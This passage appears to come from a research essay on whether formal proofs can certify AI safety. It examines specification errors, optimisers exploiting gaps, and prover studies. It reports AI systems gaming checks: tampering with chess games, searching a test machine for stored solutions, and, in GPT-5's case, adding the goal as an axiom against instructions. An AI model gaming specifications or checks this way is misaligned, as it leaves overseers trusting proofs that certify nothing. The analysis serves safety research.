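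Mathematicians are suspicious of an easy proof of an open problem because they expect the problem to be hard. An easy proof that an AI system never causes harm should raise the same suspicion, but the developer may not know how hard the proof should be and would probably be glad to have it. One remedy is to try to verify a system known to be unsafe against the same specification. If that proof also succeeds, the specification is too weak.

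The mathematical audits give slight evidence about which errors go unnoticed before release. Only three of the 14 unfaithful statements in the frozen set were too weak. If weak statements were almost impossible to notice before release, one might expect more of them to remain. But the sample is small, and the auditors may also have missed weak statements.

A better test would be to plant errors. Researchers could take specifications whose meaning is settled, such as firewall rules, and make some too weak and others too strong. Independent teams would then search for the errors with the usual tests, provers and simulations, without putting the system into use. If they found 90 per cent of the errors that made a specification too strong and 10 per cent of those that made one too weak, the claim would be nearly right even when people are looking for errors. If they found both kinds equally often,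 the claim would be wrong for specifications like those.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so it would also help if two teams separately searched the same unaltered specifications. Suppose one team finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 errors are found by both. If the searches are independent and all errors are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different errors, so about five remain. If both teams tend to miss the same errors, the true total would be higher.

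Neither experiment would work for the disputed parts of harm. Researchers need to know what the specification was supposed to mean before they can plant or count errors in it. They could test whether people notice a missing clause about poisoned water, but not whether they notice a wrong default when nobody agrees on the right one.

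## What an optimiser does with the errors that remain

Some errors will survive even a thorough search. People who think careful formalizers do well can point to a low rate of remaining errors and accept it, as engineers accept small risks elsewhere. Defenders of the lower bound can reply that a powerful AI system does not run into these errors at random, because it searches for the plans that score best, and a plan that exploits an error in the specification may well score better than one that respects what its author meant.

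### A gap that matters only when something searches

Suppose a factory owner wants to limit how much of a pollutant enters a river, and an engineer writes the rule as a maximum concentration of 1 milligram per litre. The factory produces 5 kilograms of the pollutant a day in a million litres of waste water, which is 5 milligrams per litre. A controller that can only adjust a filter has to remove four-fifths of the pollutant, so the rule achieves what the owner wanted. A planning system that also controls the pumps can add four million litres of clean water instead. This lowers the concentration to the limit, but all 5 kilograms still reach the river.

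An auditor would count one error in the specification in either case. The error does damage only when the system has a way round the rule and a reason to take it. It often has a reason, because obeying a rule usually requires some sacrifice, which the system can avoid by getting round the rule.

If the engineer had made the opposite mistake and forbidden even a trace of the pollutant, nobody could have proved that the factory met the rule. So most errors that get past a proof make the specification too weak, as three of the 14 in the frozen set do. But a rule that is too strict can still lead to a dangerous one, since an engineer who cannot get a proof may loosen the rule too far.

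A tiny gap can also matter. Suppose one in a million of the plans that a specification permits is harmful. A system that picked a permitted plan at random would do harm about once in a million decisions. A system that compares three million randomly generated plans has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful plan, and it will choose that plan if it scores highest. A tester would also need three million simulated runs to have the same chance of finding the gap. If a developer tests less than the system searches, the system will probably find some gaps first.

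### One gap among many clauses

Suppose, for illustration, that the factory's specification has 20 clauses, one for each of 20 pollutants, and that each clause independently has a 3 per cent chance of being too weak. The chance that at least one clause is too weak is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. A planner needs only one such clause to save money by polluting the river.

The clauses probably wouldn't be independent. An engineer might write one rule about concentration and copy it 20 times, so that the clauses are either all correct or all wrong. The chance of any error then falls to 3 per cent, but if there is an error, none of the 20 limits works. At the other extreme, if no two clauses were ever wrong together, the chance of at least one error would be 60 per cent. The average number of weak clauses is 0.6 in all these cases.

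Dependence has the opposite effect on clauses that guard against the same danger, such as limits on a pollutant's concentration and total daily release. As with overlapping definitions of harm, a shared misunderstanding can remove most of the protection, so it helps if different people write the clauses or the clauses rest on different ideas.

### What a successful proof selects

A search for proofs also selects for faulty statements, even if the prover has no information about what the statements were intended to mean. Suppose 3 per cent of the statements in a collection are too weak, and a prover solves 90 per cent of those but only 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 statements, it solves 270 that are too weak and 485 others. About 36 per cent of the solved statements are too weak, roughly 12 times the share in the whole collection.

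These numbers are again invented, and the result depends heavily on how hard the sound statements are:

| Share of the other statements solved | Share of solved statements that are too weak |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 0.5% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

A better prover helps in this table because it solves more of the sound statements. But if a safety property is extremely hard to prove, most of the proofs anyone finds will be of something weaker. This is worrying for a property like "causes no harm", which nobody knows how to prove for a powerful AI system.

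The selection is strongest when the system is unsafe. A sound checker will then never accept a proof that the system meets a faithful specification, so every accepted proof is of a specification that is too weak. Suppose a developer redrafts the specification after each failed proof. Each draft independently has a 3 per cent chance of being too weak, and a draft that is too weak has a 90 per cent chance of yielding a proof. After 30 drafts, the developer has about a 56 per cent chance of holding a valid proof about an unsafe system, even if everyone has acted in good faith. Independent drafts are unrealistic, since people usually learn something from a failure, but a developer under pressure to release a product may mostly learn which clauses prevent a proof.

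### What provers have done with faulty statements

The largest relevant test used conjectures recorded in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write Lean proofs and revise them using Lean's error messages. An AI model translated 492 open OEIS conjectures into Lean, and the system proved 44 that people then judged correctly formalized and previously unproven.

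In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) later ran general-purpose language models on the same 492 statements. He thinks some of the statements are probably misformalized and that these are likely to be easier to resolve. But he reports that people reviewed all 44 conjectures AlphaProof Nexus had resolved and found no misformalizations.

This is evidence against the higher figures above. If 3 per cent of the 492 statements had been too weak and the system had solved 90 per cent of those, about 13 of its results would have been flawed. With no flawed results among 44, the true share could still be as high as about 7 per cent, but not 36 per cent.

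However, Tsoukalas and colleagues do not make clear whether the 44 were all the proofs the system found or only those that passed the review. If reviewers had already set some proofs aside, finding no errors in the rest would show that the review worked, not that selection was weak.

There are also reasons to expect few errors in this collection. Adamczewski points out that the conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, and don't depend on a long chain of library definitions. Before AlphaProof Nexus could attempt a conjecture, it had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence, though this test checks only the definition.

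Nobody has reviewed the later results in the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the statements. The announcement *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* gives a total of 160 across all the experiments, at least 116 of which are outside the reviewed group. Adamczewski rechecked the accepted proofs from Claude Opus 4.8 with a second tool, which rejected the proofs for five conjectures because their Lean versions had what he calls "an unusual defect". Those five are about 3 per cent of the 147, but the defect may not have changed what the statements meant.

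Some of the disproofs look sound even without a review. Zhi-Wei Sun's 2013 conjecture about how soon the numbers 2ᵏ − *k* leave every possible remainder on division by *n* fails at *n* = 550,172. A formalizer who forgot to exclude zero would normally produce a statement that fails at 0 or 1, so a counterexample this large probably refutes the conjecture that Sun intended. The results that were easiest to obtain most need checking, since a faulty statement is likely to be easy to settle.

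Other collections show more sign of selection. AlphaProof Nexus also attempted 353 open Erdős problems and resolved nine, and experts checked each statement after the system solved it. For two of the nine, Problem 741(i) and Problem 125, the system's first proofs relied on an unintended reading of "density". Problem 125 concerns sums of two numbers, one with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. After people replaced "density" with "lower density", the system solved the corrected problem too.

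Something similar happened with Problem 57 on Ben Green's list, which asks whether two families of functions are the same. The system settled a version for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The system needed help with the intended version, which was harder. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample, people wrote the corresponding statement in Lean, and the system proved it.

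Moalla and colleagues found faults in about as many open statements as their system settled. So a large share of the statements on which the system made progress were not what their authors had intended, although the known faults affect only about 3 per cent of the 236 it attempted. The comparison is less alarming for safety because the system exposed several of the faults by disproving statements that were too strong, and a safety specification with the same kind of fault could not have been proved.

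Provers also try shortcuts that have nothing to do with the statement. Moalla and colleagues saw a model use a Lean tool to search the test machine's files for a stored solution. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into an unproved helper lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, and telling it not to made no difference. These habits mostly waste effort, because a stored solution would still have to pass the checker and Lean does not accept a proof with an unproved lemma. A valid proof of a statement that is too weak involves no trick, so the checker accepts it. The 2026 episode involving the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers, involved a separate source of failure, a flaw in the proof checker that has since been fixed in Lean.

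### When the same model writes the statement and the proof

In those cases, the prover had to take the statement as given. A model that also writes the statement can instead write one that it can prove. In earlier research, language models asked to beat a chess engine had tampered with the game instead of playing better. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models do something similar in Lean. They count a faulty translation as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful one would not, whatever the model's reasons.

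One study gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem has premises in English and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the premises prove the conclusion, contradict it or leave it uncertain. The models wrote the premises as Lean axioms, so they could easily have added an axiom that made the conclusion provable. No library limited how they translated words such as "nice".

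In the unified version of the test, the models wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. Kim and colleagues also told the models which answer to prove, and in one condition hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. They found no systematic gaming. The models mostly reported failure when told to prove the wrong answer, and when free to choose, they were right in 94 to 98 per cent of the cases where they gave a definite answer.

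The hint may have had some effect. Kim and colleagues used another language model to check the translations behind 124 wrong answers, and it classified 29 as unfaithful. The unfaithful share was 35 per cent with the hint (17 cases) and 16 per cent without it (12 cases), but these counts are small.

In the two-stage version, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. It then received them back, with an instruction not to change them, and had to supply the proof. This is roughly how a developer might try to prevent gaming. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, or about 12 per cent. In 59 of these, the new axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. It tended to do this after a genuine attempt at the proof had failed. DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs, but it mistranslated premises earlier, in the first stage.

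For example, one problem has a premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and a conclusion that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The premises don't quite connect Tokyo with those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. It still answered "uncertain", so in effect it did not count the proof. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as if it were already about the Olympics, after writing in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. The proof then succeeded, and the judge did not detect the mistranslation.

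A developer can catch what GPT-5 did by comparing two files, as mathematicians did for the Riemann hypothesis. No check that simple can catch what DeepSeek-R1 did, because the faulty statement was there from the start. Separating the two stages therefore protects a specification from later changes but does not correct errors already in it.

The absence of systematic gaming is mildly reassuring. Kim and colleagues may have overlooked some gaming, though, because the judge missed subtle errors in six of the 50 cases they checked by hand. The models were also under little pressure to game the task, since they had only three attempts at each stage and gained nothing from a successful proof. The experiment tested two models from 2025 that were asked to prove things, and a model trained for months on a reward for accepted proofs might behave quite differently. Kim and colleagues connect their results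 to the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, because a verifier cannot check whether a model translated a safety requirement faithfully.

### Whether the error rate is the right quantity

For harm to occur through a gap in a specification, there has to be a gap, the system has to find and use it, and nothing else must stop the plan. One can write the chance of this as a product:

P(harm) = P(gap) × P(system uses it, given a gap) × P(nothing else stops it, given both)

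Audits of mathematics bear only on the first factor, and only indirectly. The 14 per cent figure from *Formal Conjectures* is too high for this purpose because it includes errors that would have blocked a proof, but it may be too low for a specification with many clauses. The two corrections may not cancel out.

The second factor depends on the system. For the controller that can only adjust a filter, it is close to zero, and the weak rule about concentration does no harm. For a planner that controls the pumps and has a reason to save money, it may be close to one. The risk then depends almost entirely on whether a gap exists, so reducing the error rate helps more than it does for the simple controller. If the chance of a weak clause falls from 3 to 0.3 per cent, the chance of at least one among 20 falls from 46 to about 6 per cent. That is a great improvement, but 6 per cent is still far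 too high if the gap could lead to a catastrophe.

The error rate in mathematics is therefore not the quantity that matters most for safety, even if safety specifications have exactly the same rate. Even if defenders of the lower bound established that safety specifications contain at least as many errors as theorems do, they would still have to show that some of those errors are gaps a system would use. Opponents who brought the rate down to 1 per cent would still have to show that the remaining errors are harmless.

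The amount of search needed to find the first serious gap would be more useful to know. A developer could set a strong AI system to look for harmful plans that the specification permits, as mathematicians already use provers to expose faulty statements, and record how long it keeps finding them. If a search much larger than any the deployed system could make found nothing, that would be better evidence than a low error rate. The developer would still need people who can recognise a harmful plan. If the model of the factory tracked only concentrations, the plan to dilute the waste would look to them like one that meets every limit.
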